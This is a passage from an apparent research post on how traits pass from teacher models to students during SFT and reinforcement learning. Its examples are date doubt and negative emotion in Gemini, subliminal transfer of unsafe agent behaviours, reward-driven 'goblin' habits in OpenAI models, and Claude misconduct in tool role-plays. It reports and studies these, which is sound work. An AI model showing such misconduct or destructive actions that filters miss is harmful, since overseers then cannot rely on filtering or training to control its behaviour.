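Here $A$ is a character who doubts the date, $B$ is one who doesn't, and $D$ is the set of training prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ start out equally likely. Gemini's answers to the date prompts add 4 to the total and OLMo's subtract 4, while the answers to all the other prompts together add or subtract 2.

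| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Total | Probability of the doubting character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 6 | 99.8 |
| Dropped | Gemini | 2 | 88 |
| OLMo | Gemini | −2 | 12 |
| Gemini | OLMo | 2 | 88 |
| Dropped | OLMo | −2 | 12 |
| OLMo | OLMo | −6 | 0.2 |

These invented numbers reproduce the direction of the results. Dropping the date prompts only removes some of the evidence for the doubting character, and the rest of Gemini's answers still support it. Swapping in OLMo's answers adds evidence against that character.

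The fit doesn't show that a persona is responsible. $A$ and $B$ could just as well be two habits of handling dates, with mild examples among the other answers determining which one prevails. The team acknowledges that it can't distinguish these explanations. It also found that doubt about the date rose smoothly as Gemini's answers replaced OLMo's at random, and counts this as mild evidence for a persona. The evidence is very mild, because most kinds of gradual learning would also produce a smooth rise.

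The results weaken one version of the persona explanation, in which the model learns from SFT that it is Gemini and then adopts everything it learned about Gemini in pretraining. If that were right, all three traits should appear together, but negative emotion behaved differently from the other two.

### Negative emotion

Flash expressed less negative emotion after training on OLMo's prompts than after training on Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Something about Gemini's prompts therefore seems to matter. They might include tasks on which the teacher's answers sound frustrated, or leave open how to react to repeated criticism. The team did not test either possibility.

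Pretraining may also contribute. After SFT on OLMo's data, Flash still expressed significantly more negative emotion than OLMo did. Marks and colleagues argue that assistants express distress because they learned in pretraining how people react in distressing situations, citing Gemini's outbursts over difficult coding tasks as an example. But both base models learned from human-written text, so this alone doesn't explain why the Gemini base model produced more emotion than the OLMo one.

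### Subliminal learning

In the standard example of subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a strong preference for cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers picks up the same preference. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 for teachers and students that share a base model. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for Gemini's traits because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different random weights.

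That argument rules out only the strict form of the effect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites later work in which a teacher model passed a sentiment to students from other model families through an ordinary instruction dataset, even after the researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. That setup is much closer to the Gemini experiment than training on number sequences is.

The swaps are better evidence. Answers that mention dates had by far the most influence on doubt about the date, which suggests that the trait was passed on mainly through relevant content. The runs without the date prompts are harder to explain, because Gemini's remaining answers still passed on the doubt even though the grader found no mention of a date in any of them. Either the grader missed some mild examples, or part of the transfer doesn't depend on what the answers are about.

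Other studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it occurs only at some sizes of the added LoRA weights, disappears with full fine-tuning, and depends heavily on the surrounding prompt. If so, subliminal learning would be unlikely to cause traits in a model whose developers trained all the weights.

By contrast, *A balloon effect* (2026) describes an influence that was hard to block. The researchers fixed the values in the answers that had carried a trait, but the teacher still affected its students, though in the wrong direction. Students of the teacher with the raven trait became slightly less likely to name ravens and about 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to name snails. A filter can change what a student learns from a teacher without making the student independent of the teacher.

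*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a study of software agents, shows how difficult such effects are to measure. Researchers added a language model to catch destructive actions that a keyword filter had missed. It removed only one of 1,200 examples, yet average transfer rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. In one of the three runs, the student's score rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, which the study attributes to random variation between runs. With so much noise, a small subset of answers can seem influential by chance, which is a reason for caution about the 89 safety prompts in the Gemini experiment.

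### When the teacher has had reinforcement learning

Gemini 3.1 Pro had been trained with reinforcement learning before it wrote answers for Flash, so SFT might have passed on traits that reinforcement learning created. The Google DeepMind team writes in its conclusions that once a teacher has a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, that behaviour is easier to give to later models.

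This matters for the first post's claim if Gemini's own SFT data contain answers from earlier finished models. Suppose SFT passes on a share $a$ of the previous model's trait, and reinforcement learning then adds $r$ points. In generation $n$, the finished model's rate is

$$t_n = a\,t_{n-1} + r$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $r = 2$, the rate rises over the generations towards $r/(1-a)$, or 20%. At that level, an SFT-only model would score 18% and the production model 20%. Comparing the two would suggest that SFT produced nine-tenths of the trait, although all of it came from reinforcement learning originally.

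One could test this by building the SFT data from teachers never trained with reinforcement learning and checking whether the SFT-only model still resembled the production model. Without such a test, the Gemini comparison shows the stage at which the current model acquires a behaviour, but not which kind of training first produced it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that looks much like this. OpenAI's models began to use "goblin" and similar words in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times higher with that personality than without it.

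OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, use of these words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers given with the prompt. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words even more, and its SFT data contained many examples of them. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers become SFT data and strengthen the habit.

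The evidence for the first half of the loop is good, but the second half is an inference because OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. A fondness for goblins is also much simpler than a safety property. Still, the case shows that SFT data can contain a trait because reinforcement learning put it in an earlier model.

### Other model families

Anthropic's work on Claude found a larger role for later training than the Gemini comparison did. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model on different SFT data, and also trained three of them on documents about how Claude should behave. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. All four versions improved, including the baseline, though those that started out better stayed better. In a separate experiment, misconduct fell faster when the reinforcement learning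 tasks included tool descriptions and more varied system prompts.

They attribute the original misconduct to a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in role-plays with tools the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In support of this, training on documents about Claude's principles together with stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the misconduct rate in one test from 65% to 19%.

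Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning was not the source of the misconduct, because misconduct fell during it. But they had chosen the tasks most likely to reduce misconduct, so their result doesn't rule out that other reinforcement learning, such as training on coding tasks, increases it.

Preference optimization can clearly matter in OLMo. Sun and colleagues found large value changes in OLMo 3 during both SFT and DPO. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* compares OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after DPO and describes a harmful behaviour that emerged during that stage. The researchers ranked the DPO examples by their likely contribution to the behaviour, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Ranking examples by the model's internal activity reduced harmful responses more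 than having a language model read and rank them. Filtering can therefore work when researchers can identify the examples that cause a behaviour, even if someone reading the text would overlook some of them.
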